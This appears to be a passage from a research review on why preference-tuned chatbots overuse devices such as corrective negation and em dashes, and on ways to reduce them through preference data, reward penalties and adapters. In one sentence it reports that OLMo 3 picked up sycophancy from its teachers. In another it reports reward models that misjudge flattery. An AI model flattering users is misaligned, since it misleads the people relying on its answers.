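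Preference tuning wasn't necessary for this kind of repetition. Mistral-7B and two sizes of Alpaca, which had instruction tuning but no preference tuning, used at least one template in 89% to 99.6% of their summaries of film reviews. Preference-tuned models did so in 93% to 99% of their summaries, and people did so in 46%. Alpaca was trained on an OpenAI model's answers, though, so it may have picked up some patterns from that model.

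A pattern's presence in pre-training data explains why a model can produce it, but not why the model produces it more often than people do. Adjusted for length, OLMo's summaries contained templates about as often as human-written summaries did (0.041 and 0.040 per word). Corrective negation needs further explanation because models use it far more often than people do, and base models use it less than tuned models do.

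Promotional text could still contribute indirectly, if later training shifts a model towards a genre in which the device is common. In Boggia's human texts, argumentative essays contained 17.2 corrective negations per 10,000 words and encyclopedic prose contained 1.2. Suppose a base model matched these rates, and a tenth of its answers read like essays and the rest like an encyclopedia. Its overall rate would be 2.8. If raters liked essays and tuning raised their share to half, the rate would rise to 9.2, even though the model used the device no more often within either genre.

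Researchers could test whether a shift in genre explains the devices by sorting each checkpoint's answers by genre and comparing how often the devices appear within each one. They could also have the base model continue advertising copy. If it used corrective negation as often as the chatbot does by default, that would support the genre explanation.

### Imitation of SFT examples

Other chatbots write many SFT examples, so a model could acquire a device by copying it, without any preference for it. The best evidence for this is the rise at SFT in Peng and colleagues' five model families, but it is weak for the reasons above. DPO also raised the rate more than SFT did in both families where they could compare the two stages.

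Repeated imitation alone can also change how often a model uses a device. *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language -- It Restructures It* (2026) followed a model through successive rounds of training on its own output. Em dashes became 28.6% more common, and sentences that began with "And", "But" or "So" became 19% more common, while phrases in parentheses became 56.8% less common. The study proposes that surface features survive self-training, while features that require more complex structure decline. These examples were selected to show that contrast, and it is unclear which group corrective negation would belong to.

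A rise of 28.6% is also small compared with the differences between models. GPT-4.1 used em dashes more than seven times as often as GPT-5.4. A developer would have to repeat the whole process about eight times, with the same percentage rise each time, to produce a sevenfold difference.

If imitation explains the devices, an SFT model should use a device about as often as its training examples do. Researchers could test this on open models such as Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 by comparing the device's rate in the SFT data with its rate in the model's output. Imitation would be a sufficient explanation if the two rates matched after SFT and the model's rate stayed the same through DPO, but not if the model's rate rose well above that of the examples at DPO.

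### Questions that call for distinctions

People often ask chatbots to explain things that are easy to confuse, and a good answer may need to say what something is not. On this view, a person answering the same questions would write in much the same way.

Peng and colleagues' data give this some support. Nearly half of the commercial models' corrections were substantive, and the models made more substantive corrections than the people in the human reference, though those people had answered different questions.

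But differences in the questions can't explain differences between models that received the same ones. The five commercial models answered identical Chinese prompts, yet their rates of using the construction differed by up to a factor of 3.6. The Tülu 3 checkpoints also received identical prompts, and GPT-4o and GPT-6-sol wrote papers from the same abstracts. The theory also predicts heavy use in ordinary question answering, but in Boggia's English data Claude used the device less than people did in that genre, though the difference could be due to chance.

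A direct test would be to have people and models answer the same questions, each in two versions, one that raises a likely confusion and one that doesn't. For example, a user could ask why a computer is slow, with or without mentioning a new processor. If the theory is right, both people and models should make more corrections when the question raises a confusion, and models should make them about as often as people do in each version.

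### Left-to-right generation

A language model writes one token at a time and can't delete what it has written, so it can only correct a weak word by adding a better one after it, as in "good, indeed excellent". Boggia considers this at most a secondary influence on the devices, because a well-trained model usually produces the right word the first time.

The argument is particularly weak for corrective negation. In "it's not a hobby, it's a calling", "not" comes before "hobby". The model has already started to reject "hobby" when it writes the word, so it can't be repairing a mistake.

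Base models also write from left to right, as do the Llama models that never used an em dash. Because all these models share this constraint, it can't explain why their habits differ, although it could make a habit from another source more visible.

Revising did not consistently reduce the devices in Zamaraeva and colleagues' study, as it should have if the inability to revise were important. When the models revised their papers on the 2019 topics, GPT-5.6-sol's rate of "rather than" rose from 1.62 to 1.98 per 1,000 words, and Claude Opus 5.5's rose from 0.75 to 0.91. GPT-6-sol's rate fell slightly, but its use of "X, not Y" increased. The review did not ask for changes of style, so a better test would tell the models to improve their wording without naming any device. Another test would compare a text diffusion model, which can fill in and change words in any order, with an ordinary model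 trained on the same data.

The method of choosing each token doesn't seem to cause the repetition either. When Shaib and colleagues varied the settings that control how randomly OLMo chooses each token, about 96% to 98% of its film summaries still contained at least one template.

### Instructions to be honest

Developers want chatbots to be honest about what they don't know, and a chatbot can easily appear careful by mentioning a stronger claim and rejecting it. Zamaraeva and colleagues suspected that aiming for honesty could encourage this corrective negation, and they used UltraFeedback to test the idea with a randomised comparison.

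UltraFeedback contains about 256,000 responses from 2023 models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Bard and Llama 2. For each response, its creators picked a principle at random and added it to the system prompt. The principles included helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and "verbalized calibration", which asks the model to state how confident it is. Each principle had about eleven wordings. Because the principles were assigned at random, differences in how often the same model uses a device under different principles should reflect the instruction.

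Before running the test, Zamaraeva and colleagues recorded their main prediction, that the honesty principle would raise the rate of "rather than". The table shows how each principle changed the odds that a response contained a pattern, compared with the helpfulness principle. The researchers adjusted these comparisons for the model, the source of the prompt and the length of the response.

| Pattern | Honesty | Truthfulness | Stated confidence |
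|---|---|---|---|
| "not X but Y" | +34% | −3% | −7% |
| "rather than" | +15% | +8% | −15% |
| "instead of" | +13% | +7% | −21% |
| "not only X but Y" | −32% | −16% | −28% |

As predicted, the honesty principle made three of the patterns more common and "not only X but Y" less common. This fits the researchers' account, because "not only" strengthens a claim, while the others reject or replace one. Asking the model to state its confidence didn't make any of the patterns more common. Writing "I'm 70% confident" may reduce the need to show caution by rejecting a stronger claim.

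The effect is small. If 10% of responses contained "rather than" under the helpfulness principle, a 15% increase in the odds would bring that to 11.3%. The adjustment for length also complicates the result, because an instruction can change how long responses are. If it does, responses of equal length written under different instructions may also differ systematically in other ways. An analysis without the adjustment would show the instruction's total effect.

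The experiment also changed only the prompt, whereas the hypothesis is about training. Judges rated the UltraFeedback responses separately for honesty and helpfulness, so researchers could train one copy of a model on preference pairs built from the honesty ratings and another on pairs built from the helpfulness ratings. If honesty ratings are a source of the habit, the first copy should use more corrective negations than the second, including on prompts that don't mention honesty.

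### An experiment that would isolate the cause

The checkpoint studies are observational. A model changes in many ways at each stage, so a device may become more common as a side effect of another change. Peng and colleagues propose a controlled experiment that starts from one SFT model, keeps the prompts, the sources of the responses and the amount of training fixed, and edits the preference pairs that contain the device. Repeating each run with different random seeds would show how much the results vary by chance.

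Three versions of the training would distinguish the main explanations. The first uses unedited preference pairs. In the second, editors remove the device from both responses in every pair, changing the content as little as possible. The third uses the unedited pairs but starts from a model whose SFT examples never contained the device. The table shows how the device's rate should change during preference tuning.

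| Version | If the device itself earns a reward | If it comes with a style that earns a reward | If SFT fixes the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited pairs | Rises | Rises | Stays the same |
| Device removed from both responses | Stays the same | Rises | Stays the same |
| Device removed from SFT examples | Rises from a lower start | Rises from a lower start | Stays low |

The second version matters most, because it separates a reward for corrective negation from a reward for the kind of answer that tends to contain it. Editing can make prose clumsier, so a control group of pairs should receive the same number of unrelated edits. The researchers would also need to check for substitutes, since the model may replace "not X but Y" with "X, not Y".

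Researchers would then count how many answers contain the device, how often it recurs within an answer, and how many of those uses the context calls for. Testing both ordinary requests and research papers would show whether the habit spreads.

The experiment would need a lot of text. If the rate of "rather than" rose from 0.2 to 0.3 per 1,000 words, researchers would need about 390,000 words from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance threshold, even if the uses were independent. Detecting a doubling to 0.4 would take only about 120,000 words from each model. The DPO model's first drafts in Zamaraeva and colleagues' study total about 150,000 words.

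Nobody appears to have run this experiment for a rhetorical device. OpenAI's investigation of the goblins audited the rewards but didn't include a controlled retraining. The nearest published work, *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), studies whether models adapt to a user's dialect, such as African American English or Singlish. It trained the SFT version of a small OLMo 2 model with DPO on a fixed set of 120,000 pairs. Further runs added different numbers of matched pairs that favoured answers in the user's dialect.

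Only the largest number of added pairs made the model adapt more. This is still consistent with the idea that a slight preference can produce a strong habit. The model almost never used the dialect features to begin with, so even a large increase in their odds would have left them rare.

In the same study, researchers searched the prompts in public preference data for dialect features before training. When experts checked 18 of the matches, only 3 were real. An automatic search for corrective negation could also return false matches and mislead an experiment, so people would have to check a sample from each version of the training data.

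Choosing the model may be the hardest part. Zamaraeva and colleagues note that a good test needs a model that overuses the device and has a public training history. Tülu 3's training history is public but the model doesn't overuse the device, while commercial models do overuse it but have private training histories. Commercial developers could run the experiment on a model known to overuse the device, since they have the checkpoints and preference data.

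## Changing the preference data, the reward or the objective

Developers who are able to repeat preference tuning can try to prevent the habit by changing the preference pairs, the reward or the training objective. No published test appears to show that such a change reduces corrective negation. Boggia's small trial of DPO for this purpose failed, and most other researchers have worked on overused words, length, formatting or variety.

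### Pairs that show when a correction is needed

The writer who first suggested the hypothesis also proposed improving the rejected responses until they use the devices too, only less well. A model could then learn when to use a device. Improving the chosen responses instead would not help, on this view, because they would still contrast with plain, weak rejected ones.

Boggia proposes preference pairs whose responses have the same content but different emphasis. For example, "I am not a consultant. I am an architect of change" would be ranked below "I work as a consultant, with a focus on organisational change". Developers could use such pairs in the main preference stage to counterbalance raters' taste for emphatic phrasing. But if the plain version always ranked higher, the model might also stop making corrections that readers need.

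An invented set of pairs combines the two ideas and includes corrections that should win:

| Prompt | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Why is my bread so dense? | The cause is probably a short rise. Wait until the dough has doubled. | The cause is probably not the yeast but a short rise. Wait until the dough has doubled. |
| My bread is dense, so I keep adding yeast. Why doesn't that help? | The cause is probably not the yeast but a short rise. Wait until the dough has doubled. | The cause is probably a short rise. Wait until the dough has doubled. |
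| Is it worth keeping a diary? | Yes. Three lines a night are enough, and writing them gives you time to think. | Yes. Three lines a night are enough. A diary isn't a record, it's time to think. |
| I run every day but I'm not losing weight. Should I run further? | Probably not. Change what you eat, not how far you run. | Probably not. It's not about distance, it's about food. Eating well isn't a sacrifice, it's an investment. |

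The two bread pairs contain the same responses with the labels reversed. A reward model that ignores the prompt can't rank both pairs correctly, so the model has to learn to take into account whether the user has mentioned yeast. Both responses in the last pair contain the device, so the model can't rank them by its presence alone.

Cancelling a slight preference for a device might not take many new pairs. If the device won 578 of 1,000 pairs in which only one response had it, which matches the odds ratio for "rather than" in HelpSteer2, another 156 pairs won by the plain version would bring its weight to zero. Labelling those pairs is harder, because the verdicts of the LLM judges that Peng and colleagues tested didn't depend on whether an answer needed the correction. People would have to decide, and they don't always agree. DPO can also lower the probability of both responses when they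 are this similar.

### A test on overused words

Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, trained models on pairs that match even more closely. They had Gemma 3 12B write 2,000 pieces of fiction and listed the words and phrases it used far more often than people do. The name "Elara" was about 85,000 times as common as in human text. Whenever the model began one of the listed phrases, a program saved the text up to that point and marked the phrase's first token as rejected and several plausible alternatives as chosen. After "Once upon a time, Princess", for example, "Elara" is rejected and "Nadia" and "Freya" are chosen. The text before that token is the same for both options, so the model can't learn from differences in earlier content or length.

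They compared DPO with their own method, final token preference optimization (FTPO). FTPO stops raising a chosen token's score once it leads the rejected token's by a set margin. It also penalises changes to the scores of all other tokens. GPT-5 graded the writing out of 100. The diversity measure reflects the variety of words and phrases, and is scaled so that the original model scores 100.

| Training | Reduction in listed phrases | Writing quality | Lexical diversity |
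|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 67.8 | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 phrases | 92% | 68.9 | 101 |
| FTPO, 8,000 phrases | 83% | 67.5 | 95 |
| DPO, 2,000 phrases | 82% | 63.0 | 91 |
| DPO, 8,000 phrases | 81% | 54.6 | 74 |

So preference training can remove thousands of stock phrases with little loss of quality, at least by this judge's scores. The margin was essential for preserving quality. In a separate run without it, FTPO removed 98% of the listed phrases, but the quality score fell to 19.6.

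The comparison may be unfair to DPO. Training with both methods continued until the models ranked about 85% of the pairs correctly, but in another experiment the DPO model's writing had started to deteriorate sharply at about 40%. Stopping earlier would probably have preserved quality but removed fewer phrases, as raising β to 1 did.

Paech and colleagues suppressed corrective negation only with a separate method that works during generation, not with FTPO. The pattern is hard to capture in the pairs of single tokens that FTPO uses. The name "Elara" is recognisable as a problem as soon as it appears, but "It's not a hobby, it's a calling" begins with a word that also begins many plain sentences. Penalising "not" would also discourage ordinary denials.

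### Which differences to leave in

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even when both are weak. This seems to conflict with the call for stronger rejected responses. In one experiment on style, they trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on answers with two or three bold section headings, fewer than it normally wrote.

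| Training | Average headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with three | 4.4 |
| DPO, three preferred to two | 81.1 |
| DPO, three preferred to three | 6.1 |
| DPO, two preferred to three | 1.1 |

When every preference pair favoured the response with one more heading, the model learned to turn nearly every word into a heading. Preference tuning can therefore push a small difference in style far beyond anything in the training data. Both responses in each pair had headings, so a reward for merely including them could not have produced the increase. Raters' preferences for rhetorical devices are much less consistent than the preference for headings in these pairs.

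In the fourth row, both answers had three headings and the rate barely changed, which supports using rejected responses that are closer to the chosen ones. Matching the two responses on a device should therefore keep the model from learning that device during training, but it won't remove a habit the model already has.

Matching the preferred and rejected responses on quality is risky. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets by pairing Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes, always preferring the larger model's response, and trained the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B on each. GPT-4o rated the responses from 1 to 5. The trained model's benchmark scores rose with the gap between the paired models' ratings until the gap reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Preferring the 72-billion-parameter model's responses to those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made the trained model worse than it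 was before this training. In those runs, the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses fell, and the researchers suggest that training was suppressing good behaviour.

The chosen responses didn't have to be excellent, either. Pairs from two small models, with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, raised the average score on eleven benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The full Tülu 3 preference data, which used much stronger models and GPT-4o as the judge, raised it to 63.0.

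The two proposals are compatible if developers build pairs whose responses differ clearly in what the model should learn, such as accuracy or useful advice, and match in everything else, including style. This isn't common practice. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026), a survey of how developers build preference data, describes several methods that select pairs with a clear margin between the better and worse response. A clear margin helps training, but these methods don't distinguish margins produced by substance from those produced by style.

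Geng and colleagues also analyse a simple classifier, the student, that learns to prefer one teacher's answers to those of a weaker teacher. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ measure how closely the student, the better teacher and the weaker teacher match the truth, with 1 for a perfect match. If training stops in time and the model has enough parameters, the student improves when

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\, s$$

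Here $s$ measures how much the difference between the teachers' errors overlaps with the student's errors. If the student is at 0.8 and the teachers differ by 0.2, the left side is 0.072, so the condition fails once $s$ reaches 0.09.

In a model with many parameters, unrelated errors rarely overlap much, so most pairs of teachers help the student. But chatbots often share stylistic habits. If the better teacher uses corrective negation more than the weaker one, and the student already overuses it, $s$ could be large enough for training to strengthen the habit. The benchmarks in these experiments would not detect that. OLMo 3 picked up sycophancy from its large and small teachers in a similar way.

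### Correcting the reward model

Developers can also retrain the reward model so it stops favouring a feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs from a reward model's training data in which neither response had a given feature, such as jargon. They had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to add the feature, then paired the rewrite with the original chosen response, which they labelled as better. They mixed these pairs with ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena and trained the reward models further.

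On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 32.5% of test pairs, down from 39.4%. The gap between how often the models and people chose the response with the exaggerated feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Overall accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The original models had already chosen lists about as often as people did, and flattery less often. Because the added pairs always counted against the feature they targeted, they made the models choose lists and flattery too rarely.

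The same could happen with corrective negation, because raters in the public datasets slightly favoured several forms of it. Adding pairs in which a needed correction wins would reduce that risk. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested only the reward models' choices, so the effect on a chatbot's prose is unknown. Optimisation can also amplify any remaining preference. In the earlier calculation, with a 58% preference and a β of 0.1, halving the reward for the device would lower its final rate only from 86% to about 56%.

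### Penalising a known feature

Developers can penalize a trait directly without retraining the reward model, and they have long done this for length. According to Lambert, preference tuning lengthens answers because average users like thorough ones, which can seem more helpful or trustworthy on a quick read. Models with "funky RLHF" became so wordy that two automatic evaluations, AlpacaEval and WildBench, began correcting their scores for length. Developers also built length control into DPO.

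The same approach would work for any feature that a program can count. Let $n(y)$ be the number of times response $y$ uses a device, and let each use cost $\lambda$. The reward in the RLHF objective becomes $r(x,y) - \lambda n(y)$, and repeating the derivation of DPO gives the loss for one pair as

$$-\log \sigma\big(m + \lambda\,[\,n(y_w) - n(y_l)\,]\big)$$

where $m$ is the usual DPO margin. If the chosen response has one more use than the rejected one, the penalty term already accounts for part of its win. Training then has less reason to make the device more likely.

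If the device earns a reward of $w$, its log-odds now shift by $(w - \lambda)/\beta$ instead of $w/\beta$. The table continues the earlier example, with a 52.4% preference, a β of 0.1 and a starting rate of 20%.

| Penalty λ | Rate after tuning |
|---|---|
| 0 | 39.5% |
| 0.05 | 28% |
| 0.096 | 20% |
| 0.15 | 13% |
| 0.20 | 8% |

A small β magnifies a mistake in the penalty just as it magnifies the raters' preference. Nobody knows that preference precisely enough to set λ in advance, so developers would have to measure the device's rate during training and adjust λ. Boggia suggests aiming for the human rate in each genre while checking that the meaning hasn't changed. Automatic similarity scores are poor at detecting small changes in meaning, so people would need to read a sample.

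Even controlling for length doesn't always restore an answer's earlier form. The longer Tülu 3 answer about RLHF, with its numbered lists and bold labels, came from a model trained with length-controlled DPO. The answer might have been even longer without that control, but Lambert doesn't show one for comparison.

Corrective negation is also much harder to count than words. Boggia's Italian detector found only 52% of the corrections that people had marked. Most of the passages it flagged in model-written text were real corrections, so a penalty based on it would mostly fall on the right construction, but it can't separate needed corrections from unneeded ones.

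### When a penalty moves the habit elsewhere

Zamaraeva and colleagues expect that suppressing one phrase would lead a model to use another for the same purpose. If a model uses contrast to seem careful, it can replace "rather than" with "X, not Y". They distinguish this problem from length, which a correction can target as a single quantity.

The optimum of the RLHF objective shows how a model could switch phrases. Suppose each phrase earns a reward of 0.1, no response contains both, and β is 0.1. The last column adds a penalty of 0.3 for only "rather than".

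| Response contains | Before tuning | No penalty | Penalty on "rather than" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "rather than" | 20% | 36% | 3% |
| "X, not Y" | 10% | 18% | 27% |
| Neither | 70% | 46% | 70% |

The penalty nearly eliminates "rather than" and returns the combined rate to its starting level of 30%, but "X, not Y" is now almost three times as common as before tuning. In this calculation, the probability taken from the penalised phrase goes to the other two kinds of response in proportion to their probabilities. If many sentences needed a contrast, even more of that probability would go to "X, not Y".

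The evidence from real models is suggestive. In GPT-6-sol's revisions of its papers on the 2019 topics, "X, not Y" rose by more than "rather than" fell, so their combined rate went from 3.21 to 3.61 per 1,000 words. Claude Opus 5.5 added more of both, and its rate of "X, not Y" rose from 0.07 to 0.32. Zamaraeva and colleagues found that sentences that lost "rather than" seldom gained another form of contrast, so the new contrasts mostly appeared elsewhere in the text. The revisions show that the mix of forms can change, but they don't show what a penalty would do, because no one had penalised either phrase and the reviews asked only for changes to methods and evidence. Paech and colleagues cite work on machine translation in which models replaced banned words with slightly respelled or closely related forms.

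Removing the reward that favours a device, as OpenAI did for references to creatures, makes a model less likely to switch to another form of the same device. Developers can only do this if they can find that reward.

A penalty could also apply to a direction in a model's internal representation instead of a list of phrases. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried something similar for images in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*. Their reward model scored glossy pictures too highly. Adding "realistic" to the prompt lowered a glossy picture's score and brought it closer to human judgment, but finding such words by hand was inefficient. So they learned a direction in the space where the reward model represents prompts, and used it to correct the reward while training the image generator. They report that the resulting images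 were better and more varied than those from other methods. The equivalent for text would be a direction that separates unneeded contrasts from plain statements, however they are worded. This approach remains untested.

### Objectives that reward variety

Some methods encourage variety without targeting a particular stylistic device. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) keeps the DPO loss but changes how developers choose the preference pairs. The model generates a pool of responses to one prompt. Developers then select the preferred response from those whose reward passes a threshold, taking the one that differs most from the others. Ordinary selection would take the one with the highest reward.

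Suppose a model writes five answers. Four end on a corrective negation and have rewards between 0.85 and 0.90, while the fifth ends plainly and has a reward of 0.80. Ordinary selection picks one of the four. With a threshold of 0.75, the diversity rule would probably pick the fifth. The threshold also limits the loss in quality, because the chosen answer can't score below it.

The outcome depends on the measure of diversity. Four corrective negations about four different subjects share few words, so a measure based on vocabulary could rate them as diverse. Schaeffer and colleagues' results suggest that embeddings mostly reflect content, so a measure based on embeddings could have the same problem. To discourage a sentence pattern, the measure would have to detect it, perhaps through sequences of parts of speech. Even then, if all five answers contained the device, there would be no answer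 without it to select.

*Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) changes the loss. It scores the chosen response for diversity, novelty, surprise and quality, each with an adjustable weight. The paper draws on psychological research which finds that creative work needs all four. A stock ending might score low on novelty and surprise even when no other response in the pool uses it.

Song's survey groups these methods with three others. Verbalized Sampling prompts a model for several plausible responses and their likelihoods, Spectrum Tuning trains on many different valid outputs, and a third method gives more weight to unusual answers during training. All five aim at variety in general, and their effect on corrective negation is an open question. Paech and colleagues made the closest measurements, and found that training against 2,000 stock phrases can leave quality and lexical diversity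 intact. Their method targeted particular phrases, so the result doesn't show that a general reward for variety would reduce those phrases.

### Judging several responses together

A rater who sees only a pool of answers to one prompt also can't tell that a model ends its advice on diaries, mortgages and volcanoes in the same way. To notice that, the rater would have to see answers to different prompts together.

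Suppose a rater reads ten answers, each to a different prompt. The first corrective negation adds 0.2 to the value of the set, and each later one adds 0.05 less than the one before, so the fifth adds nothing and the tenth subtracts 0.25. The table gives the value of the whole set.

| Answers with the device | Value of the set |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Four | 0.50 |
| Ten | −0.25 |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater who compares single answers picks the one with the device 55% of the time. A rater with the same taste who compares whole sets of answers can take repetition into account, which the first rater cannot, and prefers a set with four uses of the device to a set with ten 68% of the time.

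Current group methods don't judge how often a device appears across responses. Song describes Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to one prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. The reward can still come from a model that sees one response at a time. If every response in the group has the device, they all get the same bonus for it. The comparison cancels that bonus, so training doesn't push the model to use the device less often.

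Rating whole documents would also let raters notice repetition, and combining many small judgments may make the labels more reliable. Zamaraeva and colleagues found that their two readers seldom objected to the same sentence, but estimated that 63% of the 2026 papers contained at least one use of "rather than" that annoyed at least one of them. Readers who disagree about individual sentences might therefore still agree about which papers overuse the phrase.

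Such labels are expensive because comparing two sets of ten 300-word answers means reading 6,000 words for one preference, which doesn't show which answers should change. Song describes a partial solution for long texts, in which evaluators also judge individual steps or sections. A label for the whole text could then reflect how much repetition harms it, and labels for its parts could show which uses of a device to cut. LLM judges could do the reading more cheaply, but they tend to favour longer responses.

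A program could instead count a device across a batch of responses during training and penalize it only when its rate exceeds the human rate. Boggia already divides a model's rate by the human rate for the same genre, though only to evaluate finished text. At the human rate of 8.2 uses per 10,000 words, a batch of 64 informal answers of 300 words each would contain about 16 uses, typically varying by about four by chance. Developers could detect a doubling of the rate from one such batch, but they would need to combine many batches to detect an excess of 20%.

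## Reducing the devices in a finished model

People who can't repeat a model's preference tuning can still change its prompt, choose among its outputs, rewrite them, block phrases during generation, or train a small addition to the model. All of these can make corrective negation rarer, but a lower rate doesn't show whether readers have lost useful corrections. About 46% of the uses that Peng and colleagues classified were useful. If a method removed three quarters of 100 such uses at random, it would leave about 12 of the 46 useful ones and 13 of the 54 unneeded ones.

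To test the repaired model fairly, researchers would check that it makes fewer corrections when a question is unlikely to cause confusion, and about as many as before when confusion is likely. They would also check that the answers kept their content and that no other device had replaced the first. No published study appears to include all of these checks.

### Instructions, selection and rewriting

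Boggia tried three methods that need no training, all in Italian. The first added a line to the prompt that asked for affirmative phrasing and named patterns to avoid, such as "Non è X. È Y" ("It is not X. It is Y"). Three sizes of Claude wrote 72 speeches, promotional texts and argumentative essays, with the line in half of the prompts. The second method used a program to count the device in six candidate texts and keep the one with the lowest rate. The third used a second pass to rewrite the draft affirmatively. The table gives uses per 10,000 words.

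| Genre | One-line instruction | Best of six | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oratory | 39.6 to 10.9 | 22.5 to 0 | 22.5 to 0 |
| Promotional | 32.3 to 16.8 | 82.1 to 33.6 | 82.1 to 0 |
| Argumentative essay | 56.9 to 17.2 | 75.0 to 29.1 | 75.0 to 0 |

The instruction cut the rate by 48% to 72%, selection cut it by about two thirds overall, and rewriting removed the device. These results come from small samples. The instruction test compared 12 texts with 12 others in each genre, and the change in promotional texts could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.43). The tests of selection and rewriting used two prompts per genre and included no significance test. The starting rate for promotional texts differed greatly between the experiments.

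Boggia notes that the instruction brought the average rate down to roughly the human level, which was about 14 uses per 10,000 words in oratory and 12 in argument. But the two larger models, Sonnet and Opus, overshot that level and stopped using the device altogether, while Haiku only halved its rate. If all three wrote similar amounts, Haiku still used it about 33 times per 10,000 words in speeches and 52 times in essays, well above the human level.

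Naming the patterns probably helped. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) tested a vaguer instruction, to avoid clichéd names, on 20 models that kept giving characters the same few names. Repetition got slightly worse in 13 of them, though the average change could be due to chance. A list of 20 forbidden names reduced repetition substantially.

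Selection works only if at least one candidate lacks the device. If two thirds of a model's outputs contain it, all six candidates will contain it 9% of the time. If 95% of outputs contain it, that figure is 74%. The program also doesn't account for the reason for a correction, so it could discard an answer that corrects a user's mistake and keep a vaguer one that doesn't.

A rewriting pass has a better chance of keeping useful corrections, because it can read the question and the whole draft. Boggia's version asked only for affirmative prose, so it didn't try to keep them. Asking a model to remove unneeded corrections may not be enough, because the LLM judges in Peng and colleagues' study preferred the device whether or not it was needed. But one of those judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could label individual uses when it followed the decision tree, although people had to audit its labels. A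 rewriting prompt could include the tree's questions, such as whether anything in the conversation had made the rejected alternative plausible.

Boggia did not measure whether any of the three methods changed a text's meaning. The detector also counted only the "not X but Y" family, so a model could have switched to *piuttosto che* ("rather than") without affecting the results.

### Ranking pairs and changing what a model writes

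Boggia also trained two LoRA adapters. An adapter leaves a model's original weights unchanged and adds a small adjustment to some of them:

$$W' = W + k\,BA$$

$W$ is one of the model's weight matrices, $B$ and $A$ are two much thinner matrices that training adjusts, and $k$ sets the adapter's strength. For a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, training an adapter of rank 32 (the narrow dimension of $B$ and $A$) adjusts 256,000 numbers instead of 16 million. Developers can remove the adapter later or change its strength.

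The first adapter used DPO on 570 pairs, each with an emphatic text and a plain paraphrase. It learned to rank most training pairs correctly, but on new Italian prompts the rate of corrective negation rose from 60.3 to 68.9 per 10,000 words. The second adapter used SFT on the plain texts from 797 pairs, and the rate fell from 75.4 to 1.7. Boggia inspected the second adapter's outputs and found them coherent and on topic.

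The DPO result is possible because ranking a pair correctly requires very little change in what a model writes. Suppose a model gives an emphatic sentence a probability of 40% and its plain paraphrase 1%:

| Wording | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Emphatic sentence | 40% | 36% |
| Plain paraphrase | 1% | 0.95% |
| All other wordings | 59% | 63.05% |

The emphatic sentence lost a tenth of its probability and its plain paraphrase lost a twentieth. DPO scores each response by how much its probability has changed relative to the reference model, so the paraphrase now scores higher, as intended. But the model writes the paraphrase slightly less often than before. If all the lost probability went to other emphatic wordings, the device would be slightly more common than at the start.

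SFT avoids this problem because it directly raises the probability of the plain text. A model trained on hundreds of examples without the device will tend to stop using it. But it may also learn to leave out corrections that a reader needs, since none of the examples show when to make one.

The pilots can't show that SFT is the better method, because they differed in more than the training objective. The SFT adapter had twice the rank and was trained on 40% more pairs, which Boggia had filtered for similar meaning. The apparent rise under DPO may also be noise. If each sample contained 10,000 words and the uses were independent, a difference of 8.6 would be smaller than the typical chance variation of about 11. To compare the methods fairly, researchers would train both adapters on the same pairs, from the same starting model and with the same rank, and repeat each run several times.

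DPO can suppress unwanted text in other settings. In *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, Kutalev and Markoff (2024) used it to reduce responses that repeat a passage over and over. They built about 40,000 pairs, with normal responses marked as chosen and repetitive ones as rejected, then kept roughly 7,000 in which neither response was more surprising to the model than most of its own output. Training on these pairs cut the share of responses with repeated passages from 11.7% to 3.55% on prompts that tended to cause repetition. In a larger model, training on about 6,000 pairs cut the share from 20.43% to 8.71%.

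This suggests DPO may need more pairs, or pairs closer to what the model would write, but Kutalev and Markoff did not test how each factor separately affects repetition. Their task was also easier than Boggia's, because a looping passage looks very different from a normal answer and is never useful to readers.

### Turning the adapter down

The SFT adapter nearly eliminated corrective negation, so Boggia tried running it at lower strengths. The table gives uses per 10,000 words, based on 12 texts for each genre and setting.

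| Adapter strength | Oratory | Promotional | Argument | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 64.5 | 68.5 | 51.3 | 61.4 |
| 0.25 | 33.3 | 96.0 | 38.2 | 55.9 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 32.7 | 37.5 | 23.4 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 7.7 | 12.3 | 6.7 |
| Full | 0 | 14.1 | 0 | 4.7 |

The overall rate fell steadily, but each genre responded differently. At a strength of 0.5, the device had disappeared from speeches but remained common in essays. In promotional texts, the rate rose at first, which Boggia attributes to the way adapters behave at intermediate strengths. With only 12 texts per setting, the rise could also be due to chance.

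Boggia recommends choosing a strength that matches the human rate in each genre, such as 0.75 for argument. But the human rate of 12 for argument comes from a single author, Beccaria. It may also be much too high, because most of the Italian detector's hits in human text were false. If the error rates from Boggia's hand check apply here, the real human rate for argument is closer to 2, while the adapted model's is about 10.

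Matching the rate would also not ensure that the model kept the right corrections, because a single strength setting applies to every sentence. Boggia reports no test of which uses remained. Activation steering, another method Boggia suggests but did not test, would have the same limitation. This method would compute the average difference between the model's internal activations on emphatic and plain paraphrases, then subtract some multiple of that difference as the model writes.

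### Blocking a phrase during generation
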